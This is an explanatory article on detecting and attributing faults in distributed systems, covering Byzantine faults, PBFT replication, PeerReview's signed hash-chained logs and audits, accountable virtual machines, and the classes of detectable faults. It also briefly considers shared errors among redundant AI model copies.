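# Fault detection and accountability as alternatives to fault masking in distributed systems

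## How does detecting a fault differ from masking it?

A distributed system is a group of computers or programs, called nodes, that work together by exchanging messages over a network. A node can go wrong in many ways: a disk fails, a program has a bug, an intruder takes over the machine, or its operator alters the software for private advantage. *Accountable Distributed Computing* (Kuznetsov, 2022) describes two major ways of dealing with such faults, fault tolerance and accountability. A fault-tolerant system prepares for failures in advance by keeping extra, synchronised copies of a service, so that the system stays correct even when some components do not. An accountable system detects a failure afterwards and produces undeniable evidence against the component that caused it.

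Masking is a form of fault tolerance in which several nodes, called replicas, do the same work and the correct ones outvote the faulty ones, so users never see the fault. With detection, the fault takes effect and the system discovers it afterwards. Accountability is a stricter form of detection that must also produce evidence tying the fault to a particular node, and a node that behaved correctly must always be able to disprove any accusation against it.

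### Faults, signatures and replicas

A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol that a node should be following, up to and including deliberate lies and collusion with other nodes. The name comes from a story told in 1982 by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors who may send one thing to one general and the opposite to another. (Lamport later recalled that the generals were at first Albanian, until Jack Goldberg suggested finding another name.)

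Hash functions and digital signatures appear throughout the subject. A hash function reduces any piece of data to a short digest. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same digest, so the digest commits its author to the data behind it. A digital signature is a value that a node computes from a message using a private key that only it holds. Others can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot forge it. Nodes usually sign a message's digest because this is faster than signing the whole message.

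The classic technique for masking faults is state machine replication. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines a state machine as a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it processes, not on timing or other activity in the system. Because such a program is deterministic, all correct copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order will produce the same output. A program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a valve doesn't qualify, because its results depend on how fast it loops. Schneider's remedy is to have a separate client read the sensor and send each reading to the program as a request, which every replica can then process identically.

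### One wrong answer, masked

Suppose four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, run a service that keeps the balance of a bank account, and replica 3 is faulty. The balance is 100, and a client asks to withdraw 30.

In the protocol from *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), the client sends its request to replica 0, the primary, which orders requests by giving each one a sequence number and then forwards the request to the other replicas. The replicas exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they hold the same request under the same number, and each one carries out the request once it has matching votes from three of the four replicas, including itself. A quorum is a set of votes large enough for a protocol to commit a decision. Any two quorums of three share at least two of the four replicas, and at most one of those is faulty, so two different requests cannot both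 get a quorum for the same sequence number.

Replicas 0, 1 and 2 now reply that the new balance is 70. Replica 3 replies 700. The client waits until two replicas have sent the same result, one more than the number that could be faulty, and accepts 70. It does not need to find out what is wrong with replica 3.

Masking one faulty replica takes four replicas, even though three would already give a majority of two to one. If up to *f* of *n* replicas may be faulty, the system has to be able to proceed after hearing from only *n* − *f*, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the missing answers may belong to correct replicas that are slow, in which case *f* of the answers received may come from faulty ones. The other *n* − 2*f* answers must outnumber these, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. With three replicas, one of them faulty, the system might have to act on two answers, one right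 and one wrong.

The bound applies to networks in which messages can take arbitrarily long. In Schneider's approach, 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough to outvote *f* wrong outputs, once the correct replicas have the same requests in the same order. Lamport and colleagues showed that if messages reliably arrive within a known time, signatures let the correct nodes agree no matter how many nodes are faulty.

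### The same answer, detected later

In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006), Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel instead proposed having a single replica handle each request and respond immediately. The other replicas check its response later, when they have less to do.

Suppose the withdrawal request goes to replica 3. It returns a signed answer of 700, which the client accepts because it has no other answer to compare it with. The customer then spends 500. That night replica 1 audits replica 3. It obtains replica 3's signed log of requests and answers, starts a trusted copy of the program (the reference implementation) from the old balance of 100, feeds it the logged requests, and gets 70 where the log has 700. Replica 1 can give the signed log to any other node, which can repeat the calculation. If replica 3 had logged 70 to hide the error, the log would contradict the signed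 answer that the client holds. PeerReview, a system built on this plan, also handles nodes that keep two logs or refuse to hand one over.

The other nodes can now stop dealing with replica 3, and somebody can correct the balance. But the wrong answer reached the customer hours before anyone proved replica 3 faulty, and the 500 is gone. Whether the bank can accept this loss depends on whether it can get the money back.

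Masking protects the customer from a fault but can let faulty replicas accumulate. A client that has accepted 70 has no reason to investigate the 700 from replica 3, so replica 3 stays in the group. If replica 2 then fails too, two of the four replicas are faulty and the guarantee no longer holds. Haeberlen and colleagues recommended detectors for systems that mask faults too, so that operators could find and repair faulty replicas before this happens.

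### Noticing, knowing and proving

Noticing that something is wrong, identifying the node responsible, and proving it to someone who did not observe the fault are different things, though they are easy to confuse.

In the Byzantine generals problem, a general can detect that someone is lying without being able to tell who. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is misreporting a loyal commander's order, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which happened.

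Suppose the commander now signs his orders, and the lieutenants pass the signed orders to each other. If the commander is the traitor and orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, both lieutenants end up with both orders, each with his signature. Signing contradictory statements for different audiences is called equivocation. Because only the commander could have signed the two orders, the lieutenants can use them to prove his equivocation to any outsider who knows his signature.

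A node can also identify which node sent a false answer but be unable to prove it to others. Signatures had slowed down earlier systems, so in normal operation Castro and Liskov's replicas instead use message authentication codes, short tags that sender and receiver compute from a shared key. The tag lets the client verify that the answer 700 came from replica 3, but a third party can't rule out that the client made the answer up. As Yumerefendi and Chase pointed out in *Strong Accountability for Network Storage* (2007), anyone who holds a shared key can use it to forge the other party's messages. A protocol can therefore mask faults very well without producing evidence of them, which would have to be signed data that any third party can check and that a correct node could never have produced.

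A fault is even harder to establish when a message is missing. If one node reports sending a message and another reports never receiving it, there are three possible explanations, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel list in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*: the sender never sent it, the receiver got it but reports otherwise, or the network lost it. A third node cannot tell which is true from the reports alone, but it can deliver the disputed message itself and wait for an acknowledgment. If the receiver acknowledges the message, the third node passes the acknowledgment back to the sender, which settles the dispute. If no reply comes, the third node has observed the silence directly, but the reply may only be late.

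For this reason, accountable systems distinguish exposed nodes from suspected ones. A node is exposed when somebody has proved it faulty. It is suspected when it is not answering, and the suspicion ends when it answers. A correct node on a bad connection may be suspected for a while, but nobody should ever be able to expose it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a revocable suspicion is older than the work on accountability. It comes from research on crashes, the mildest kind of fault, in which a node simply stops. If messages can take arbitrarily long, other nodes cannot tell a crashed node from a very slow one. This underlies the well-known result that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one node may crash.

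Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), got round the problem by giving each node a failure detector, a component that lists the nodes it suspects of having crashed and that may be mistaken. In the simplest version, every node regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. A node that waits too long for a neighbour's message adds the neighbour to its list. If the message then arrives, the node removes the neighbour from the list and allows it more time in future. Chandra and Toueg judged detectors by completeness (whether they eventually suspect every node that crashes) and accuracy (how well they avoid suspecting nodes that are still running). They proved that nodes can reach agreement even if their detectors never stop making mistakes, as long as most nodes are correct and, after some point, at least one correct node is never suspected.

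Crash detection does not involve blame, since there is no misconduct to prove and a node wrongly suspected of crashing continues to take part as before. Blame became a concern with services shared by several organisations. Yumerefendi and Chase (2004) proposed that each service keep digitally signed records of its actions, or snapshots of its internal state, which others could use to detect tampering and prove who was responsible for an unexpected result. They had contractual relationships in mind, where a provable action might be legally binding. A year later they argued that accountability should be a basic design principle for dependable distributed systems, but acknowledged that nobody yet had a general technique that would work for any application.

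Haeberlen and colleagues adapted Chandra and Toueg's two properties of failure detectors, completeness and accuracy, to systems where faulty nodes can send false messages. A detector is complete if, whenever a correct node observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually generates evidence against at least one faulty node. It is accurate if it never generates valid evidence against a correct node. This accuracy requirement is stricter than that of Chandra and Toueg's weakest crash detector, which may wrongly suspect some correct nodes forever. Completeness does not cover faults that affect no correct node, and when several nodes collude, the evidence may implicate only one of them.

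They also acknowledged that "fault detection is weaker than masking" and is no use against a fault that destroys every copy of an important document. They recommended it for faults with limited or recoverable effects, such as freeloading (using a shared system without contributing to it), censorship and denial of service. A year later, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) added the example of a cash machine that pays out money it should not. Unlike masking by itself, detection can deter faults, because an operator who expects exposure has a reason not to cheat and some reason to keep software patched and properly configured.

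### When every replica is wrong

Masking depends on the replicas failing separately. Schneider assumes that each failure affects at most one processor, and relies on physical and electrical isolation to make that true. This is reasonable for a burnt-out power supply, but much less so for a bug in a program that every replica runs, or for a password that opens all of them. Castro and Liskov make the same assumption and say that justifying it against attackers would require different implementations of the service, different operating systems, and a different root password and administrator for each node. Yumerefendi and Chase warn that voting is vulnerable to "groupthink" when an attack compromises several replicas at once, and offer accountability as a complementary alternative.

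That argument is fair for an attack, because a compromised replica departs from its proper program and an audit can show this. A shared bug is different because it can cause a common-mode failure, in which several components fail at once from the same cause. Suppose the program that computes balances is wrong, so all four replicas answer 700. The client receives four matching replies, and an auditor who replays the log on a reference implementation with the same bug also gets 700 and finds no fault. Haeberlen and colleagues define a faulty node as one that does not follow its protocol, so by their definition no node here is faulty.

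Redundant AI systems may be especially exposed to faults that all the copies share. To get a more dependable answer, a developer can put the same question to several copies of one model and take the majority answer, or have one copy check another's work. If the copies share an error, the majority answer will be wrong, and a perfect record of each copy's output will only show that copy behaving as the model normally does. How often this happens is an empirical question, but when it does, no copy is outvoted and perhaps no copy can fairly be blamed. Attribution, which means deciding which component or shared cause produced a bad outcome, would then have to look past the individual copies to the model they have in common, or to whoever decided to use several copies of it as a check. Can techniques designed to pick out one faulty node among correct ones help with that?

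## How does PeerReview expose a misbehaving node?

PeerReview works for any distributed system whose nodes run deterministic programs and can sign their messages. Haeberlen and colleagues explain it by starting from an idealised design, FullReview, in which a trusted entity relays every message. All correct nodes then see the same messages in the same order and can check them against a formal specification of the system, so they immediately detect any message the specification forbids. But real networks have no such relay, formal specifications are hard to write and keep up to date, and the work grows at least with the square of the number of nodes.

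In PeerReview, each node keeps a log of its own messages. A small set of other nodes, called its witnesses, audit the log by replaying it on a reference implementation. A dishonest node could falsify its own log, so most of the design is meant to ensure that doing so leaves signed evidence.

### A server that grants more than it has

In an example from the 2007 paper, a server has 10 units of some resource, such as storage space. A client asks for units with a REQUEST message. If the server has enough left, it replies with a GRANT and reduces its stock. Otherwise it holds the request until other clients free some units by sending a RELEASE.

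Suppose client A requests 5 units and client C requests 8. A correct server would grant A's request and keep C waiting. This server grants both, so it has promised 13 units out of 10. Neither client can see anything wrong, because a server with 10 free units may grant 5, and it may also grant 8. To hide what it has done, the server keeps two logs, one for A and one for C:

| Entry | Log for client A | Log for client C |
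|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received REQUEST 5 from A | Received REQUEST 8 from C |
| 2 | Sent GRANT 5 to A | Sent GRANT 8 to C |

Each log, taken alone, is a perfect record of a correct server.

### The log and the authenticator

Every log entry has a sequence number sₖ, which must be higher than the one before, a type tₖ, such as SEND or RECV (received), and some content cₖ, such as the message and the name of the other party. The node also computes a hash for each entry:

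hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

H is the hash function, and || means joining pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed, publicly known value in place of the previous hash. Because each hash is an input to the next, changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

An authenticator is the node's signature on the pair (sₖ, hₖ). It is only 156 bytes in the original implementation, but it commits the node to entry k and every entry before it. If the node later produces a log whose hashes don't lead to hₖ, whoever holds the authenticator can prove to anyone that the node tampered with its log. An auditor can inspect only the last few entries by requesting them and the hash before them, recomputing the chain from there, and comparing the result with the signed hash.

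Because the formula uses the digest of the content, H(cₖ), a node can replace bulky content with its digest in the log it sends to a witness, and the witness can still verify the chain. PeerReview does this with a node's outputs, since the witness regenerates them during replay.

A linear chain is slow to search because proving that it contains a very old entry requires supplying everything between that entry and the signed hash. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree-shaped log in which the size of such a proof grows only logarithmically with the log's length.

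### Commitment: each side gets the other's signature

The hash chain prevents a node from changing its log after signing it. It does not prevent the node from leaving a message out in the first place, or from recording one that nobody sent. The commitment protocol deals with both. When client A sends its request for 5 units:

1. A adds a SEND entry to its own log. It sends the request together with its previous hash, the entry's sequence number and its signature on the new hash.
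2. The server recomputes the new hash from these items and checks the signature. If the signature is wrong, the server discards the message. Otherwise it now holds A's authenticator for the request.
3. The server adds a RECV entry to its log and returns an acknowledgment with its own previous hash, sequence number and signature.
4. A recomputes the server's hash and checks the signature, and so obtains the server's authenticator for the RECV entry.

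The grant travels back in the same way, with the roles reversed. A then has two of the server's authenticators, one for receiving the request and one for sending the grant. C also has two, for its request and grant of 8 units. Since each client recomputes the hash from the message it received, the server cannot send a GRANT 8 and sign an entry for a different message.

A RECV entry is acceptable only if it includes the sender's authenticator. The server's easiest way to hide its fault would be to falsely log that A had released its 5 units before C's request arrived, which would make both grants legitimate. But it cannot forge A's signature on that release, so it has to record its exchanges with A and C in separate logs.

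### Consistency: catching a forked log

A node that receives authenticators must eventually forward them to the signer's witnesses. A and C therefore send theirs to W, one of the server's witnesses. W picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks the server for all log entries in that range. If the server has kept a single log, the entries will form one chain, and every authenticator W holds will match a hash in it.

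W has four authenticators, two for entry 1 and two for entry 2. If the server hands over the log it kept for A, the hash of entry 2 will differ from the one it signed for C. Together, that log and C's authenticator prove that the server has kept inconsistent records. If it hands over the log for C, A's authenticators prove the inconsistency in the same way. Merging the two logs afterward doesn't help the server either, because it changes the hashes.

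Sequence numbers may have gaps, so a more careful server could use odd numbers in one log and even numbers in the other, and then no two authenticators would have the same number. But W can ask for the log segment that connects an authenticator given to A with one given to C. A node can produce such a segment for every pair of its authenticators only if it has kept one linear log.

W also extracts from the server's log all the authenticators that the server has received from other nodes, and sends them to those nodes' witnesses. Without this step, a server could protect a misbehaving client. Suppose C obtains some units and then requests more without releasing the first ones, which a correct client never does. Only the server sees both requests, and it could fail to forward C's authenticators. But its log must contain them, because RECV entries require them. Once W has passed them on, C's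 witnesses can demand the matching entries from C.

This step can take many messages, since each witness of one node may have to contact each witness of another. A recent design for a trusted network card, *TNIC* (2025), avoids the exchange by putting a counter in the card. The card attaches an authenticated number to every outgoing message, and the host computer's software can't alter the count, so a node can't send conflicting messages under the same number. In the version of PeerReview built on this card, witnesses still replay logs but no longer have to search for forks. However, everyone has to trust the card and the companies that make and configure it.

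### Audit: replaying the log

Suppose the server keeps a single, truthful log, since keeping two would expose it. The log records a request for 5, a grant of 5, a request for 8 and a grant of 8. All the server's authenticators now match.

W audits the server at regular intervals. It takes the most recent authenticator it has from the server and asks for all log entries added since the last audit. It then starts a copy of the server's reference implementation from a recent snapshot in the log. A snapshot records the program's complete state at some moment, and this one shows 10 free units. W feeds the copy the inputs from the log, in order. The copy grants A 5 units and has 5 left. When it receives C's request for 8, it puts the request aside and sends nothing, because only 5 units are left, but the log has a GRANT 8 at this point.

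This mismatch proves that the server is faulty. The evidence is the authenticator that covers the grant, plus the log from the snapshot onwards, which any other node can also replay.

So any log the misbehaving server hands over will expose it. The log will conflict with what the server has signed if it is false, and with the reference implementation's output if it is true. Neither check requires written rules for how a correct server behaves. Yumerefendi and Chase's accountable storage service, from the same year, needed such rules and a trusted place to publish its logs.

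### Challenge and response: when a node does not answer

The server can still refuse to hand over any log. Because a missing response doesn't prove that the server is faulty, W marks it as suspected and issues a challenge. The challenge must contain enough evidence to convince any correct node that a correct server could answer it.

PeerReview has two kinds of challenge. An *audit challenge* contains two of the server's authenticators. These authenticators prove that the server either has the corresponding log entries or is faulty, so a correct server can always respond with the log segment that connects them. A *send challenge* contains a message that the server appears not to have acknowledged. The server's witnesses deliver the message again, and the server can either accept it now or resend its earlier acknowledgment.

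Correct nodes can refuse to deal with the server while they suspect it. A server that stays silent to hide its 13 promised units will therefore lose its clients, even though nobody can prove what it did.

### Evidence transfer: telling everyone else

At this point W may be the only node that has evidence of the fault. Every node therefore periodically fetches the evidence that other nodes' witnesses have collected. In practice, it only needs evidence about nodes it interacts with, directly or indirectly.

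Suppose a new client, D, wants storage from the server. D obtains C's authenticator and the conflicting log segment from W, checks them, and marks the server as exposed. If W has only an unanswered challenge, D marks the server as suspected and sends it the challenge whenever the server contacts D. This prevents the server from ignoring W while continuing to deal with D.

D can check W's evidence without having to trust W. In the expanded version of their paper, Haeberlen and colleagues define six forms of evidence and the conditions under which each is valid. Nodes discard any evidence that doesn't meet these conditions.

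| Evidence about a node | Valid only if |
|---|---|
| Audit challenge | It contains two authenticators that the node signed, the later one with the higher sequence number |
| Audit response | It contains a well-formed log segment, signed by the node, whose hashes match both authenticators |
| Send challenge | It contains a message addressed to the node |
| Send response | It contains authenticators that the node signed and that confirm a log entry for its acknowledgment of the message |
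| Proof of inconsistency | It contains an authenticator and a log segment, both signed by the node, with different hashes for the same sequence number |
| Proof of invalid behaviour | It contains a log segment, signed by the node, and a matching snapshot from which the replay fails |

Nodes treat the subject of a valid proof as exposed, and the subject of a valid challenge without a valid response as suspected.

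### How a correct server clears itself

Now suppose that the server is correct. It granted A's 5 units and kept C waiting, and C's operator wants to discredit it.

C could report that the server is ignoring its request. The witnesses then deliver the request, the server acknowledges it, and the suspicion ends. The server doesn't have to grant the 8 units, because the acknowledgment only shows that the request is in the log, where the replay will confirm that the server was right to wait. C could also report that the server refuses to produce its log, but this requires two authenticators signed by the server. If they are real, the server has the log entries and hands them over, and if C made them up, the signatures are invalid and other nodes ignore the challenge.

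C cannot prove that a correct server forked its log, because it would need two authenticators with the same sequence number, and the server never uses a number twice. Nor can C prove that the server behaved incorrectly, because the server records its inputs and outputs faithfully, so anyone who replays its log will get the same outputs.

This also holds when the accuser is a witness. A dishonest witness can keep quiet about a fault but cannot invent one. PeerReview therefore needs only one correct witness for each faulty node, however many dishonest ones there are, whereas voting requires a correct majority.

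### The exact guarantees

Haeberlen and colleagues define which faults are detectable before stating what PeerReview guarantees. Each message has a *history*, which for a correct sender is the sender's log up to and including the sending of that message. A history is *valid* if the node's program could have produced it. Two histories are *consistent* if one is the beginning of the other. A message is *observable* if it leads, directly or through a chain of other messages, to an event on a correct node.

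A node is *detectably faulty* with respect to an observable message it sent if either the message's history is invalid, or the node sent another observable message with an inconsistent history. The server that kept a single log meets the first condition because the history of its GRANT 8 is invalid. The server with two logs meets the second because its two grants have valid histories, but neither history is the beginning of the other. A node is *detectably ignorant* if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message that a correct node sent it.

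PeerReview guarantees completeness, which has two parts:

- Eventually, every correct node permanently suspects every detectably ignorant node.
- If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, then eventually every correct node exposes or permanently suspects some faulty accomplice of that node with respect to the message.

It also guarantees accuracy:

- No correct node permanently suspects another correct node.
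- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The accomplices are the nodes that the faulty message affected and that sent further messages as a result. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that correct nodes expose or permanently suspect "either i itself or some faulty accomplice of i", where i is the culprit. Correct nodes can't always catch the culprit itself, because the evidence against it may pass through another dishonest node. For example, the server might collude with client C and send A a grant that depends on C's second request. The server's log links that request to the grant. If the server hands over a true log, C's witnesses obtain C's authenticator and can pursue C. If the server falsifies or withholds the log, correct nodes expose or suspect the server, and C may escape. Colluding nodes can therefore sacrifice one of their number to protect another, but they cannot all escape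 if the fault reaches a correct node.

"Eventually" sets no deadline. In practice the delay depends mostly on how often the witnesses audit, which was every ten seconds in the 2007 experiments. In one experiment, Haeberlen and colleagues had three faulty nodes in a peer-to-peer email system try to censor a stored object. One user stored the object and went offline. Ten seconds later another user came online and asked for it, and the three nodes, which held all the main copies, replied that it didn't exist. The two users were never online at the same time, so they could not have exchanged information directly. The witnesses exposed all three nodes after their first false reply, and the system restored the object from a backup store.

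A second experiment tested a video-streaming system in which 100 clients were supposed to forward content to each other. One client that refused to forward anything was exposed and received no more content. Another tried to freeload by forwarding content only when its witnesses challenged it. PeerReview could not prove this client faulty, and it still received most of the stream on time. But it sent more traffic than an honest client, because it had to answer all the challenges as well as forward the content.

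### What PeerReview assumes

The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

1. **Each node's program is deterministic.** Otherwise a correct node's replay could differ from its log, and witnesses would expose it wrongly.
2. **A message between two correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.** This ensures that a correct node can answer every challenge and end every suspicion.
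3. **The hash function is secure.** If someone could find different data with the same hash, a faulty node could swap entries in its log, and an accuser could pass off a false log as somebody else's.
4. **Each node has a signing key bound to a unique identity, and nobody can forge its signature.** Signatures tie the evidence to a node. The unique identity stops an exposed node from coming back under a new name.
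5. **Each node has access to a reference implementation of every other node's program, which can save and load snapshots.** The witnesses need it to know what a correct node would have done, and the snapshots save them from replaying everything from the beginning. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of AI agents, points out that agents based on language models have no such implementation.
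6. **For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.** If a faulty node has only faulty witnesses, they can all ignore what it does. PeerReview may then miss faults, but it will still never expose a correct node.

Only the last assumption can fail without putting innocent nodes at risk. Choosing too few witnesses makes the system less likely to detect misbehavior, but a mistake in the reference implementation or an unnoticed source of nondeterminism can produce convincing evidence against an innocent node.

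Few real programs are fully deterministic, so developers have to make them deterministic. If a program uses the time, PeerReview records the time of each event and runs the replay on a virtual clock. If several jobs run at once, it can record the order in which they finished and enforce that order in the replay. The cases that Haeberlen and colleagues had missed unexpectedly exposed several bugs in the email system, which its developers confirmed. These bugs depended on accidental timing, so they appeared in either the original run or the replay but not in both, and PeerReview flagged the difference.

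Random choices are harder to deal with. Programs usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a witness who knows the seed can reproduce them, and PeerReview puts the seed in the snapshot. But Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *CSAR* that whoever audits the node then learns any secrets it chose at random and can predict its future choices. If a server bills its customers by sampling their usage at random, a customer who knows the seed can keep usage low whenever a sample is due. Letting the node choose a new seed after each audit would not help, because a dishonest node could choose one that favours it.

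Their solution starts with a coin toss that produces a seed no single party can control. From this seed, the node computes a chain of numbers, mostly by taking cube roots modulo a very large number whose prime factors only it knows, and hashes the results to get its random values. An auditor can check the chain backwards by cubing each number. Extending the chain requires taking cube roots, and there is no known efficient way to do that without the prime factors. The auditor can therefore verify every random choice the node has made without being able to predict the next one.

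### Replaying unmodified software

To use PeerReview, developers must change a program's source code and understand it well enough to remove its nondeterminism. For a network file server, one of the original test applications, this took a 467-line patch to the Linux kernel, partly because the file system placed data on the disk at random. Nobody could do the same for a whole operating system with dozens of programs whose source code isn't available.

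*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) moved the logging outside the program. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, in which an operating system and its programs run as they would on real hardware. The software that runs the virtual machine, called the monitor, controls all its input and output, so it can record all the nondeterministic inputs regardless of which programs run inside.

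The monitor keeps a PeerReview-style log of messages and adds whatever else the replay will need, including clock readings and hardware interrupts, which are signals from a device that make the processor stop what it is doing. An interrupt has to arrive at exactly the same instruction in the replay. The time of day is too imprecise for that, so the monitor records the position in the program and the number of branches it has taken. It doesn't have to record what the machine reads from its virtual disk, because the auditor has a copy of the same disk. The replay then reproduces even bugs that depend on the timing of parallel threads.

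Suppose Alice relies on software running on Bob's computer. Haeberlen and colleagues call Bob's machine correct if a reference machine that starts in the same state and receives the same network messages could produce the same network output. Alice collects authenticators from the messages Bob's machine sends her. To audit the machine, she requests its log, checks the log against the authenticators, and replays it on her own copy of the virtual machine.

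Alice can detect a fault in Bob's machine even though Bob controls the monitor and could tamper with it. If he falsifies the record of messages, it will not match the authenticators that Alice holds. If he leaves it intact, Alice has the exact messages that his machine sent and received. When the machine is faulty, no correct run could have produced those messages, so the replay will fail whatever else Bob puts in the log.

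Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. Players agree on a virtual machine with the game installed, and each can later replay the others' logs. If a player with 30 bullets fires 31 shots, no sequence of inputs to the real game can produce the last one. The researchers examined 26 cheats from internet forums and found that all of them had to be installed inside the virtual machine, which would make the replay fail. They ran four of these cheats, and each time the cheater failed the audit and the honest players passed.

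The audits detected all 26 cheats, but for 22 of them detection depends on how the cheat is built. For example, a cheat that aims a player's weapon automatically could run on a separate device and send the game fake mouse movements, which would replay as ordinary input. The other four, which include unlimited ammunition, change the game's messages in ways that no input could produce, so an audit would detect them however they were built. The players also have to block software installation in the virtual machine they agree on. Otherwise a player could install a cheat during the game, and the replay would install it too and show no discrepancy.

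The prototype could give each virtual machine only one processor core, because the commercial software it was based on could not replay more. Replaying a log of 2,216 seconds of the game took 1,977 seconds, nearly as long as the game itself. For programs that run for weeks, Alice can instead audit selected stretches between two snapshots, but she will miss any fault outside them. Such a fault may do permanent damage. If Bob's machine corrupts its own state during an unaudited stretch, the next snapshot will contain the corruption, and everything after it will replay correctly.

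## Which faults can a signed log not expose?

A PeerReview witness checks a node's messages against the program that defines what they should be. It will therefore miss any fault that never changes a message to a correct node, and any conduct that the program allows. Other faults give the witness grounds for suspicion but no proof. The witness may also fail to check the node at all.

### Faults that leave no mark on a correct node

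If a server's processor is overheating but the server still sends the right messages, its log will show no fault. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that detecting such a fault requires a more powerful detector, such as one with access to special hardware. Witnesses can detect the fault only once it changes a message, as when the overheating processor miscounts the free storage and the server grants units it doesn't have.

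False reports about the outside world are harder to deal with, because they do appear in messages. Suppose a weather station measures a light breeze but reports a gale, and enters "gale" in its log as the instrument reading. A witness feeds that reading to the reference implementation, gets the same report, and finds no fault. A node can't forge a message from another node without that node's signature, but no other node signs the instrument reading. Checking the report takes separate information about the same weather, such as a satellite image or readings from nearby stations.

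Dishonest nodes can also cover for each other. If a server conceals an improper second request from client C, at least one of the two will still get caught if the request influences anything the server later sends to a correct node. Otherwise, nobody outside the conspiracy will ever have evidence that C broke the protocol.

Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults of little practical relevance because the faulty nodes appear to the correct ones to be behaving correctly. That seems right for storage quotas but less convincing for confidentiality. A server can answer all of a customer's requests correctly while secretly passing the customer's files to an accomplice, and the leak harms the customer.

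### Silence

If client A obtains 5 units and doesn't release them, it may still be using them, its RELEASE message may be on the way, or it may be hoarding them. Other nodes can suspect A of hoarding, but they can't prove it to anyone else. For the same reason, it is harder to blame nodes for stalling a vote than for contradicting themselves in one.

Suspicion of a node can also lapse. Nodes can't store their logs forever, so PeerReview lets them discard entries older than some limit, which Haeberlen and colleagues say should be at least on the order of months. A node that has merely refused to answer may become trusted again once the entries it withheld have passed that limit. An exposed node stays exposed, because others can check the evidence against it without the rest of the log. Refusing to answer isn't a very attractive way to cheat, since the node has to stay silent for months after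 each offence, and a human operator can revoke its certificate in the meantime.

### The letter of the protocol and its purpose

Witnesses enforce the protocol as written. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a cooperative storage system whose users declare how much space they will contribute. If the software accepts zero, a user can contribute nothing and store as much as the system permits. Doing so defeats the purpose of the system, but the user's log will replay without a discrepancy.

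The simple storage protocol has a similar gap because it can deadlock, leaving nodes waiting for each other forever. If clients may draw on two servers at once, one client can hold all of the first server's units while waiting for the second's, and another can do the reverse. Neither client has broken a rule, so an audit can't identify a culprit or free the units.

In both cases the remedy is a better protocol. If the protocol requires a minimum contribution, witnesses can expose any node that stores less. If it includes a rule that prevents deadlock, a node can cause deadlock only by breaking that rule, so there is a faulty node to identify. But someone has to foresee the abuse and write a rule that a program can check. And because the reference implementation serves as PeerReview's specification, any bug in it counts as correct behavior, including one that the node and its auditor share.

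### Four classes of fault

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) worked out which faults a detector can catch when its only evidence is signed messages. Their detector runs alongside an existing distributed algorithm without changing its behavior, and each node keeps announcing which nodes it considers faulty. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov consider a set C of correct nodes and a set S of suspects, at least one of which is faulty, and ask whether the correct nodes can attribute the fault to some member of S.

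The correct nodes use messages to rule out *executions*, or possible histories of the whole system. If node K receives a message that D signed, for example, K can rule out every execution in which D never sent it. The correct nodes pool their positive facts (a message was sent or received) and negative facts (a message was *not* sent or received), then check whether the suspects behaved properly in any remaining execution.

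In one example, nodes F and H each send D a number between 1 and 10. D adds the two numbers and sends the result to K, which receives 23. The highest possible sum is 20, so at least one of D, F and H is faulty, but K can't tell which. D may have received 7 and 5 and added them wrongly. F may have sent 18 and H 5, in which case D's arithmetic is correct. All three may be faulty.

If S contains only D, the fault is ambiguous, because D has an innocent explanation. If S contains all three, no innocent explanation is left. The four classes follow from this kind of test:

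| Class | Definition | Example | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Some execution in which every node is correct fits all the facts | A false weather report | No |
| Ambiguous | No such execution exists, but one in which all of C and S are correct fits all the facts | The result 23, with only D in S | No |
| Omission | No execution in which all of C and S are correct fits all the facts, but one fits the positive facts alone | A server that never acknowledges a request | Yes |
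| Commission | No execution in which all of C and S are correct fits even the positive facts | A server that grants 13 units out of 10 | Yes |

Every fault falls into exactly one class. To prove that non-observable faults are undetectable, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct two executions that look identical to the nodes in C, one in which the fault occurs and a second in which every node is correct. Detection would require the nodes in C to accuse a suspect in the first and nobody in the second, but they have the same information in both. The proof for ambiguous faults is similar, except that in the second execution the faulty node is outside S.

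A signed log helps K investigate the 23 because K can ask D for the numbers it received. If D produces F's signature on 18, that exposes F. If D produces a signed 7 and a signed 5, that exposes D. If D produces nothing, K can only suspect D, and F may remain undetected even if it did send 18.

Detection gives a weaker guarantee for omissions than for commissions. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov require only that no correct node stays under suspicion permanently, so a correct node on a poor connection may be suspected repeatedly, as long as it is always cleared. Which faults are detectable also depends on what counts as evidence. If every message had to arrive within a known time, the correct nodes could establish an omission once that time had passed and would never need to withdraw the accusation.

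### How many messages detection takes

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculated how many messages fault detection requires correct nodes to send, in the worst case, for each message of the original algorithm. Let *f* be the maximum number of faulty nodes and |N| the total number of nodes.

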